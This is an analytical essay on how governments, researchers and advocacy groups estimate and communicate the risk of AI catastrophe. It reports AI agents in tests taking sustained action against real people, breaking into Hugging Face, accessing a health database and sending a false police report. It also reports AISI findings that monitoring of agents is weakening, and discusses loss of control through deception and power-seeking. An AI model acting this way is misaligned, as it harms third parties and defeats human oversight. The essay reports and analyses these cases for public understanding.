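The British government divides dangers into acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, and chronic risks, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. It classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, covers 26 such risks. It gives no probabilities because the government found that the usual methods work less well for lasting, interconnected problems, and used workshops and scenarios instead.

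The analysis covers AI in four pages. It lists dangers including biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, child abuse images, job losses and cyberattacks. It also says that AI might help people design biological weapons, and that an arms race could make international agreement harder. It acknowledges that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but doesn't describe a scenario in which people lose control of AI. Someone who read only this document would conclude that the British government regards AI mainly as a tool for criminals and a threat to jobs.

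In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government's next risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for the Cabinet Office, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the government treats AI as a chronic risk, but that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which does include these scenarios. He did not give their likelihood or impact. A week later, in an answer for the science department, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress with transformative impacts".

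The chronic category suits slow harms such as the loss of jobs, but a loss of control could also be sudden. The government tries to connect the chronic and acute categories by making departments show how each chronic risk worsens acute ones. That should cover an AI system that helps a criminal attack a bank, but it could easily miss a system that attacks the bank on its own, because there is no acute entry for that.

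The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, describes several possible futures without estimating how likely each one is. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios first developed in 2023. The five current scenarios range from disappointing progress to a take-off with strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks", according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). A minister can test a policy against all five without deciding which is most likely. But the scenarios end in 2030, and GO-Science states that they are not government policy. The UK government's earlier *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* had an even shorter horizon, because the government found the technology's implications hard to assess. That is a good reason to keep a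 forecast short, but a short forecast leaves out the period that worries people most.

### What the AI Security Institute measures

The British government also tests AI systems itself, through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was founded in 2023 and is a directorate of the science department. By the time AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its researchers had studied more than 30 frontier systems, looking at abilities that included hacking, chemistry and biology.

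Many of the results are precise. AISI found, for example, that two leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, perform about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A government can use this gap to estimate how long it has between a dangerous ability first appearing in a closed model and that ability appearing in an open model, which nobody can withdraw. The gap doesn't measure how likely anyone is to use that ability to cause a catastrophe.

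*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports on how easily people can catch AI agents misbehaving. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another's actions, written reasoning or both, and to block harmful actions. AISI's pre-release tests of new models show that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some of them faster than the researchers expected. The institute's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), states that "Alignment is not solved".

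A small drop in the success rate of monitoring can let through many more harmful actions. Suppose, for illustration, that agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions a year and monitors stop 99% of them, so that 10 succeed. If the monitors' success rate falls to 97%, 30 succeed, three times as many, even though the agents are no more inclined to cause harm. The effect on catastrophic risk would depend on how bad the worst of those 30 actions could be.

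In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests. On 12 October, AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that dangers now arise during development, before a company releases anything.

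All of this is evidence about the risk, but AISI doesn't publish a probability of disaster. To get one from its results, a reader would also need to estimate how capable future systems will be, what they will tend to do, how many firms will use them carelessly and how governments will respond. Tests of current models provide some evidence for each of these estimates, but not enough to settle them.

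### Irving's 50% and the institute's silence

Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist and now has the same job at Resolution. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in Time, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he wants them to pause AI development now. AISI, by contrast, wrote nine days later that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

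Irving writes that he is "not claiming precision". The figure reflects his view that several basic disagreements about AI are unresolved and will probably stay so until it is too late to change course. But an unresolved question doesn't automatically justify an estimate of 50%. Nobody has settled whether aliens will visit Earth this century, yet few people would put the chance at 50%. Irving's number therefore depends on his further arguments about what AI could do, what it would be motivated to do and how people would respond, and readers should judge it by those.

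His estimate may not reflect the institute's private opinion. He spent years with access to its work, but he doesn't present the 50% as a finding from confidential tests, and his former colleagues may disagree with him. The officials who speak out are also unlikely to be typical, because a former official who thinks everyone may die has a stronger reason to write an essay about it than one who thinks the risk is 1%.

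The opposite mistake is to treat the institute's silence as reassurance. A simple formula shows when silence is informative. If H means that an institution privately believes the risk is high, and L that it believes the risk is low, then

odds of H after silence = odds of H before × P(silence | H) / P(silence | L)

An institution that never publishes probabilities of disaster would be silent whether it thought the risk was high or low, so its silence isn't evidence either way. AISI seems close to this case. An agency that almost always announces serious dangers might stay silent only 10% of the time if it thought the risk was high, and 80% of the time if it thought the risk was low. Its silence would then divide the odds that it thought the risk was high by eight. But an agency that feared causing panic might be more willing to publish a low estimate than a high one, and then its silence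 would raise those odds.

Before drawing a conclusion from a missing number, a reader should find out what the institution normally publishes. The register has no score for AI, although the government scores many other dangers. This absence is much less significant than it looks, because Jarvis's answer shows that officials put AI in a different category and keep the loss-of-control scenarios somewhere else.

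### The American assessment

The United States has come closer than Britain to an official study of AI as a threat to human survival. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Their departments gave the work to a research centre that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs for the government. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), reviews the published literature on six dangers. Although it was written for the government, its findings don't necessarily reflect the official opinion of the Department of Homeland Security.

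The Act asks for estimates of likelihood wherever they are feasible and credible. For some of the dangers, Willis and colleagues could provide them.

| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and observations of space |
| Supervolcano eruption | About once in 15,000 years | Clear signs of past eruptions, but incomplete records |
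| Warming above 4°C | Below 1% | Observations and models, less certain for later decades |
| Nuclear war this century | Published estimates run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect ones less so |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The fifteen-thousand-year figure implies a chance of about 0.5% that a supervolcano erupts by 2100. That is a tenth of the median expert's estimate of 5% for an AI catastrophe, though most such eruptions would probably not kill a tenth of humanity. Estimates are best for dangers that depend least on human choices, such as supervolcanoes, whose odds no law can change. Willis and colleagues write that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe depends on human decisions about safety and use.

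They give two reasons for not centring their report on probabilities. First, the evidence on new dangers is so thin that they would have little confidence in any estimate, even one from a careful survey of experts. Second, the six dangers come from such different processes that a single scale would be more misleading than informative. They prefer to describe step by step how each danger could unfold, so that officials can see where to intervene.

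The second reason holds for some decisions. An official deciding whether companies should be able to roll back a faulty AI system can learn more from a description of the failure than from an argument over whether the probability is 1% or 10%. But Congress can't use step-by-step descriptions alone to decide how to divide a limited budget between asteroids and AI. Any division implies a view about how likely and how bad each danger is, and omitting the probability only makes that view harder to criticise. A wide range, like the one the report gives for nuclear war, would have been more useful than no number.

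In a footnote, Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence is not the same as low probability. Low confidence means new evidence could easily change the current view, in either direction, so readers who take "deeply uncertain" to mean "unlikely" are misreading the report. Its summary names human disempowerment as a possible consequence of AI and warns that AI could also make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous.

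For most of the dangers in the report, the researchers list ways to respond and recover, such as stockpiling food. For AI, they write that this is not applicable because nobody knows enough about how the disaster would unfold. They do list ways to prevent one, including a pause in development until safety protocols exist, though only as an option. They also recommend that governments plan for a risk when its assessment has adequate evidence. Applied strictly, that advice would postpone planning for AI, although they add that planners should adapt to uncertainties that research can't remove.

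The assessment is also two years old. When the researchers found little empirical evidence about AI risk, no AI agent had yet escaped its test environment and broken into another company's systems. The researchers might describe the evidence differently today, but they would probably still find too little to estimate a probability.

### Europe puts loss of control into its rules

The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States by expecting companies to assess the danger themselves. Its AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so a systemic risk could be far smaller than a global catastrophe.

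The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes.

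The code shows that its drafters found loss of control plausible enough to be worth checking for, but not that the EU thinks it likely. Fire regulations likewise cover buildings that will almost certainly never burn. The drafters' judgment isn't entirely independent of the scientific panels, since Yoshua Bengio helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter.

The code also asks companies to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but lets them use a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". A company could therefore send regulators a probability of losing control that the public never sees, or describe it only in words. Companies also set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta refused.

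### How Chinese officials describe the danger

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) comes from a national standards committee on cybersecurity that works under the country's internet regulator. It lists the risk that AI could escape human control alongside more familiar ones, such as leaks of personal data and harmful content. It proposes grading risks by what a system does, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. The framework is non-binding guidance and gives no probability that people will lose control of AI.

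In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

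Qiushi's authority comes from its publisher, the party's Central Committee. Its editors probably wouldn't print a warning about human extinction if the leadership considered the idea absurd or harmful. But the journal carries many kinds of articles, and an essay there has less authority than a speech by Xi Jinping, a party decision or a law. The essay shows that concern about human survival is now acceptable in official Chinese debate, but not that the leadership has adopted a particular estimate of the risk or that Chinese companies must slow down.

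### When actions and statements differ

American officials have often argued against slowing AI development. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed outside testing and government power to block risky training. Late in 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed that plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Someone who heard only such statements would think the administration considers the danger small.

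Its actions in June 2026 suggest otherwise. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, though the order said it did not require licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and Anthropic had to withdraw the models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

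An action can reveal something about the beliefs behind it, because it has a cost. If an intervention costs C, the feared harm is L, and officials think that the intervention reduces the chance of harm by r, then acting makes sense only if

r × L > C, or r > C / L

Suppose the withdrawal cost the American economy $500 million, and officials feared a cyberattack that would do $100 billion of damage. They must then have thought withdrawing the models reduced the chance of such an attack by at least 0.5 percentage points. If they feared $10 trillion of damage, a reduction of 0.005 percentage points would have been enough. A reader can therefore infer a minimum for the reduction in probability (r) multiplied by the damage (L), but not for either one alone, and can't infer a probability of extinction.

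The Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access, which suggests that officials were worried about who would use the models. If they had mainly feared that the models would escape human control, they would have had as much reason to restrict American users, and more reason to restrict training. Governments also act for political and economic reasons, so the June measures are good evidence that officials considered these models dangerous in some people's hands, but weak evidence about the risk of human extinction.

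A government's actions can thus reveal a different assessment from its statements, in Washington and elsewhere. British ministers left loss of control out of the register they publish, but their officials included it in an internal one. A government can also express more concern than its actions show, as in the Qiushi essay, which required almost no sacrifice from the Chinese government. When statements and actions conflict, whichever required more sacrifice usually deserves more weight, but only for the danger it addresses.

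| Assessment | Outcome considered | Horizon | Form of the judgement | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, National Risk Register | Emergencies in the UK, which AI may worsen | Two or five years | Likelihood band and impact score, but none for AI itself | The government |
| UK government, Chronic Risks Analysis | Misuse of AI, bias, job losses, an arms race | No fixed date | Description and possible futures | A minister and the chief scientific adviser, in forewords |
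| Taylor and colleagues | AI agents misbehaving without anyone catching them | Recent systems | Test results and trends | Eight researchers at AISI |
| Irving | Everyone dies | No date for the deaths; two to ten years to act | About 50% | One former official |
| Willis and colleagues | Catastrophes that AI causes or worsens, including disempowerment | 30 years under the Act | "Deeply uncertain" | RAND researchers, not the department that asked |
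| US measures of June 2026 | Not stated as a risk estimate; apparently misuse by foreigners | Immediate | An order and export controls | The president and the Commerce Department |
| EU code of practice | Four systemic risks, including loss of control | No fixed date | Each company's own estimate, in numbers or words | Companies that choose to sign |
| Chinese governance framework | Many risks, including loss of control | No fixed date | Description and a grading scheme | A national standards committee |
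| Qiushi essay | Threats to human survival | A future intelligence explosion | A warning, without a probability | A party journal |

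## How campaign groups present the risk

Campaign groups usually describe the danger more plainly than governments do because they want somebody to act. They disagree about whether people should most fear extinction, the damage AI already does, or the rules that would hold AI back.

### The case for stopping

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, takes the starkest position. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares set out the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers don't write a modern AI's goals but train a huge network until it performs well, and that nobody can look inside and read what it has learned to pursue. Its real goals may match the intended ones only in the situations that came up in training. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no human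 interference, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a reason to get rid of people and the ability to do it. Engineers made aircraft safe by learning from crashes, but in their view nobody would survive this kind of failure to learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion applies only if someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, and they want an international ban to prevent that. This is partly why MIRI dislikes p(doom), a single number for the probability of an AI catastrophe. In a footnote to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI calls such a number "defeatist" because it hides the difference between a disaster people can't prevent and one they could prevent but won't. In another note, MIRI corrects Hinton's claim that Yudkowsky is 99.999% sure of doom, which it says would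 be "an insane degree of confidence".

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls the book's thesis "a speculative hypothesis" that a financial bubble has amplified. "Speculative" is fair, since the argument is about a machine that nobody has built. The point about a bubble is weaker, because investors can overpay for a technology that is dangerous anyway. A better objection is that people may get more than one chance to make AI safe. If weaker systems misbehave first, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, engineers can study those failures and fix the causes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a fix may work on a system too weak to get around it and then fail on a stronger one. Tests on current models can't fully settle that dispute.

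Other groups want similar measures without claiming that disaster is nearly certain. ControlAI lobbies lawmakers in Britain and the United States for a ban on superintelligence. PauseAI organises volunteers and protests in support of a treaty that would pause the training of the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, publishes open letters and a scorecard of AI companies, and runs advertising campaigns. Its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, argues that without regulation companies are in "a race to the bottom" and lack incentives to put safety first, as quoted in Magzter. His argument requires only a modest risk. MIRI likewise says that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the field. Opponents of a pause usually reply that it would fail because less careful developers would carry on.

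### The case that extinction is a distraction

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, thinks that talk of all-powerful AI helps the companies that build it. In *The AGI Mythology*, it points out that AGI has no agreed definition or date, so a promise that it is near is hard to refute. Such promises attract investment and give governments an excuse to leave today's systems alone. AI Now says warnings of extinction have much the same effect. They make flawed products sound supremely capable, encourage an arms race with China, and reduce the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. AI Now also cites the 1980s, when the US government spent a billion dollars on a similarly ambitious AI programme that failed by its own standards.

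The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in 2021, takes a similar view. Its research director, Alex Hanna, and the linguist Emily Bender reject the whole idea of AGI in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). When FLI called for a six-month pause on training the largest models in March 2023, Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied that AI was already causing harm because of companies' choices, such as exploiting workers. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American that vague extinction scenarios serve as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems.

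Attention is limited, so work on catastrophic risk could well distract from present harms, but there are signs that it often doesn't. The British government's analysis of chronic AI risks covers fraud, bias and job losses and has no loss-of-control scenario. Some people also work on both problems. *Can Humanity Survive AI* gives the example of Sam Bowman, who signed a 2023 statement on extinction and has also done research on reducing algorithmic bias. The Future of Life Institute says in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* that it has a partnership with Florida's state agencies to protect families from harmful AI companions. Safety campaigners like to ask whether work on long-term climate change distracts from oil spills. The analogy is only partly convincing, because burning less oil reduces both problems, while a ban on superintelligence would do little for someone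 who loses a job to today's software.

AI Now's argument about who benefits is a good reason to check the companies' claims, but a warning can help a company raise money and still be true. The Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch holds a middle position in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but objects when superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models already need regulation.

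### The case against regulation

Industry-backed groups fear that governments will do more damage than AI. The investor Marc Andreessen agrees with safety campaigners that AGI is possible but expects it to bring an age of abundance. Leading the Future, a political group that his firm helps to fund, wants a single national framework instead of different rules in each state. People in this camp argue that more people will die if AI that would speed up cures is delayed, that rules burden small companies more than large ones, and that American rules don't bind Chinese developers.

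Delay would do real harm, but little compared with even a modest risk of extinction. If advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of all deaths, then with a little over 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. The argument about China therefore matters much more. If a delay in America only gave the lead to less careful developers, it would lose those 10 million lives and also raise the risk of extinction.

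Tegmark's reply is that AI is the only American industry that makes powerful technology and is "completely unregulated". He said this when FLI published an earlier edition of its scorecard. The claim is no longer accurate, since California now has a law on frontier AI, and New York and Illinois have passed their own.

### Collected quotations

MIRI's page contains comments that eleven well-known people made between 2011 and 2025. All eleven signed the same statement on extinction, so the page can't show how opinion is divided. It mentions Yann LeCun only as sharing the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and omits his view that extinction fears are wrong.

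The quotations also refer to different outcomes and time periods, which readers will miss if they remember only the percentages, along with the speakers' doubts. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was asked about the chance of extinction within a year of the development of roughly human-level AI. He answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Victoria Krakovna, also at Google DeepMind, gave about 20% "off the top of my head" as her own chance of dying from AI before 2100.

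The words around a quotation can change its meaning. MIRI quotes Hinton's estimate of more than 50% but leaves out his all-things-considered estimate of 10–20% from the same answer. TechSpot reports that at another time he gave the same range for the chance that AI systems "will take over", which is not the same as extinction. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* gives the context of an answer from March 2023. A CBS interviewer asked him for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity and said he could laugh the question off. Hinton laughed, put it between "naught percent and 100 percent", and then said it was "not inconceivable". The full answer is closer to a refusal to estimate than to the warning those last two words suggest on their own.

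Readers can check a quotation by finding the original interview, reading the question and the few sentences after the quotation, and looking for a more recent statement by the same person. They can then look for equally qualified people whom whoever collected the quotations left out.

### Tracing the 48%

MIRI's page opens with a survey of "738 attendees" of two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. According to MIRI, 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that the outcome of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

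The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the predecessor of its 2023 survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either conference in 2021 and received 738 responses, some of them partial, between June and August 2022. Mistakenly describing the respondents, who may not have attended, as attendees makes MIRI's claim slightly weaker than it could be, since publishing at these conferences is better evidence of expertise than attending them.

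The response rate was 17%, which MIRI doesn't mention. If only 25% of everyone invited were worried, the worried researchers must have been about 2.8 times as likely to respond as the rest. A commenter under Grace (2023), *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, suspected a bias like this because the survey's front page carried the logos of AI Impacts and MIRI itself. Grace has since written in the AI Impacts FAQ that invitations with different logos get similar response rates. That makes a large effect less likely, though the logos could still affect who responds without changing the overall rate.

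MIRI's version also leaves out that the question asked respondents to assume machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 48% gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance under that assumption. Someone who saw only a 50% chance of such machines ever existing, and no danger without them, could be in this group with an overall estimate of 5%.

The rest of the results are less alarming. The median respondent gave the worst outcome a 5% chance, and 25% of respondents gave it no chance. On average, respondents gave good outcomes a 50% chance and bad ones 31%. "Extremely bad" could also include disasters short of extinction. Grace concluded from the survey's two more direct questions that much of the category probably meant disasters on the scale of extinction, though only 149 people answered one question and 162 the other.

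The figure is also old. It spread quickly, and by May 2023 AI Impacts listed ten works that had cited the survey, five of them in the New York Times. But by the 2023 survey the share was down to 38%. MIRI could have replaced the old figure with a similar one from the newer survey, because 47% gave at least 10% when the question was directly about extinction or disempowerment. (Newer figures bring new mistakes. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the 5% median as a mean, when the mean was about three times as high.)

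The survey supports MIRI's conclusion that concern about an unprecedented disaster is "widespread in this field", but it doesn't show that half of AI researchers expect a disaster, or that half put the overall chance of extinction at 10% or more.

### A figure from the other side

AI Now also cites a survey to show that researchers don't share the industry's confidence about AGI. In this poll of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed. O'Donovan and colleagues give the same percentage and report 475 respondents.

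The question was about one method of reaching AGI, so a researcher who expected AGI within ten years through some new method could also have answered "very unlikely". The 76% figure is good evidence against companies' promises that larger models alone will produce AGI, but it doesn't show that researchers think AGI is far away or that it would be safe. The results are also at least 21 months old and date from when AI agents could do much less. The UCL team's finding that "only 3%" prioritise existential risk has a similar weakness, because each respondent could name only one worry.

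### Counting signatures

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement urging the world to make it a priority to prevent AI from causing human extinction, as with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Fortune (2023) described them as "calling for urgent regulation of AI", but the statement doesn't mention regulation. It also gives no probability or date, so people with very different estimates could sign it.

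The statement showed that some insiders, as well as outsiders, were concerned about extinction. It couldn't show how common that concern was, because nobody counts the people who read a letter and decline to sign it. The UCL team found 165,226 authors of recent papers when it looked for AI researchers to survey, so a letter signed by 1,000 of them would show only that at least 0.6% agreed.

The statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Signing it therefore indicates support for a specific policy. But anyone could sign online, and more than 100,000 people did, so the total mostly measures public support and how widely the campaign spread. To judge expert opinion, a reader should count only signatories with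 relevant knowledge and check whether the text commits them to a probability, a policy or just a general concern.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer 2026 edition, FLI staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, sorted into six domains. Seven outside reviewers gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. FLI converted the letters into numbers (a C+ is 2.3), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

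| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F |

Existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall grade, which also covers watermarks, user privacy and whistleblowing policies, so the grade is not a measure of catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ for existential safety, and Anthropic's overall lead comes from the other domains. Small differences can also change a company's grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C since the previous edition, but its score was only 0.02 below the boundary. If four reviewers graded each domain, two of them could have restored the C+ by each raising one grade by one step.

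FLI set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell which facts mattered most. Two indicators also reward companies for agreeing or cooperating with FLI itself, by endorsing the 2025 superintelligence statement and by answering FLI's survey. FLI chose the reviewers too, and at least two of them are campaigners. David Krueger initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel chosen by FLI's opponents might have given different grades, though that doesn't make these reviewers' grades wrong.

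FLI relies mostly on public evidence and acknowledges that it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broad range of tests. But FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the ranking doesn't reflect an important disclosure OpenAI made the following month, that agents in its own tests and training had broken into Hugging Face.

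The Future of Life Institute says openly that the index is meant to create "reputational pressure". The most useful part of the index may be the evidence behind the grades, which anyone can read and check. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took its headline from one such finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Readers can verify this by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

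### Company leaders' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, the non-profits Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The groups accuse the companies of breaking California's law against unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including letting AI improve itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Plaintiffs normally have to show a loss of their own, and Swenson (2026)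 reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups say they have had to divert resources from other work.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens largely with the AI companies' own warnings. The plaintiffs write that the companies "assign terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. But the only number in the company leaders' statements that follow is Amodei's 25%, which wasn't an estimate of extinction. The plaintiffs also quote Altman's remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", which he made in 2015, before OpenAI existed. They take it from an article published nine years later.

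The newest quotation comes from a document Anthropic filed with the US financial regulator two days before the lawsuit. In it, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover, without saying how likely that is. Companies word such filings carefully because investors can sue over misleading statements, but they also have a reason to list every imaginable disaster, so that nobody can later accuse them of hiding one.

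The plaintiffs in the lawsuit treat the leaders' warnings as admissions by people who know the technology and have every reason to play down its dangers, whereas AI Now sees such warnings as part of the sales pitch. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* had earlier criticised the companies for warning of AI-enabled cyberattacks while fighting safeguards. That criticism is consistent with using the companies' warnings in court, because the warnings can be accurate even if the companies are hypocritical.

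The plaintiffs' better evidence is recent incidents, which don't depend on forecasts. They allege that AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall on Georgia's vote counts. These incidents differ greatly in seriousness, so a total would mean little.

No court had ruled on the claims when the suit became public, and a ruling might reveal little about the risk of extinction. A judge could stop the companies because their agents hack other people's computers, even if she thought extinction absurd. She could also think extinction likely and still decide that only Congress can halt an industry. Companies may also change what they do before a court rules. After Florida asked a court in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, OpenAI said it had paused training its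 most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing alone doesn't prove that Florida's request caused the pause.

### Advocates can be right

A slanted selection of evidence doesn't make a conclusion false. People often become advocates because they studied something and found it alarming, and Yudkowsky has worked on this problem for more than twenty years. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. This idea is central to MIRI's argument. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts. Understanding the arguments may make people worry more, or people who aren't worried may see no reason to read them.

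Advocates choose what to show, so they can mislead without making a false statement. In the 2022 survey, 9% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 50%, and 25% gave it zero. If all 738 respondents had answered that question, MIRI could have listed about 66 experts who thought such an outcome at least as likely as not, and its opponents could have listed about 184 who gave it no chance. Readers need the full distribution to know what experts think, and advocates rarely provide it. Advocates' arguments are easier to judge than their selections of expert opinion, because a reader can test each step without knowing what they left out.

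## Which kind of expertise counts

Even a complete list of expert opinions wouldn't tell a reader which experts to believe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for their work on AI, yet Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction and LeCun says such fears are wrong. *Experts* (Goldman 2001), a philosophy paper on how laypeople should choose between specialists who disagree, lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each specialist gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, interests and biases, and track records. All five have problems in the AI debate. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of them, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinctions, and each side accuses the other of bias.

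Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, which only specialists can check, and exoteric ones, which a layperson can check too. Whether a certain training method gives an AI system lasting goals is esoteric, but a layperson can check whether someone has quoted a conditional probability as an overall one or made a mistake in multiplying probabilities. Lay readers can therefore catch some bad arguments about AI risk, even though they can't confirm which of the rest are sound.

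A reader can also compare how experts handle objections. If one answers them all and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman counts that as some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that speed and polish are much poorer signs, because people can rehearse them. This test does little to separate the leading figures in the AI risk debate, who have all had years to prepare replies. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman and casts doubt on whether laypeople can reliably settle such disputes by rating the experts.

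Credentials are the most familiar form of third-party appraisal. Goldman treats them as a kind of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. No established field has agreed on the fundamentals of AI-caused extinction. A Turing Award certifies a major contribution to computing but doesn't cover extinction risk, which is why three people with the award can disagree sharply about that risk.

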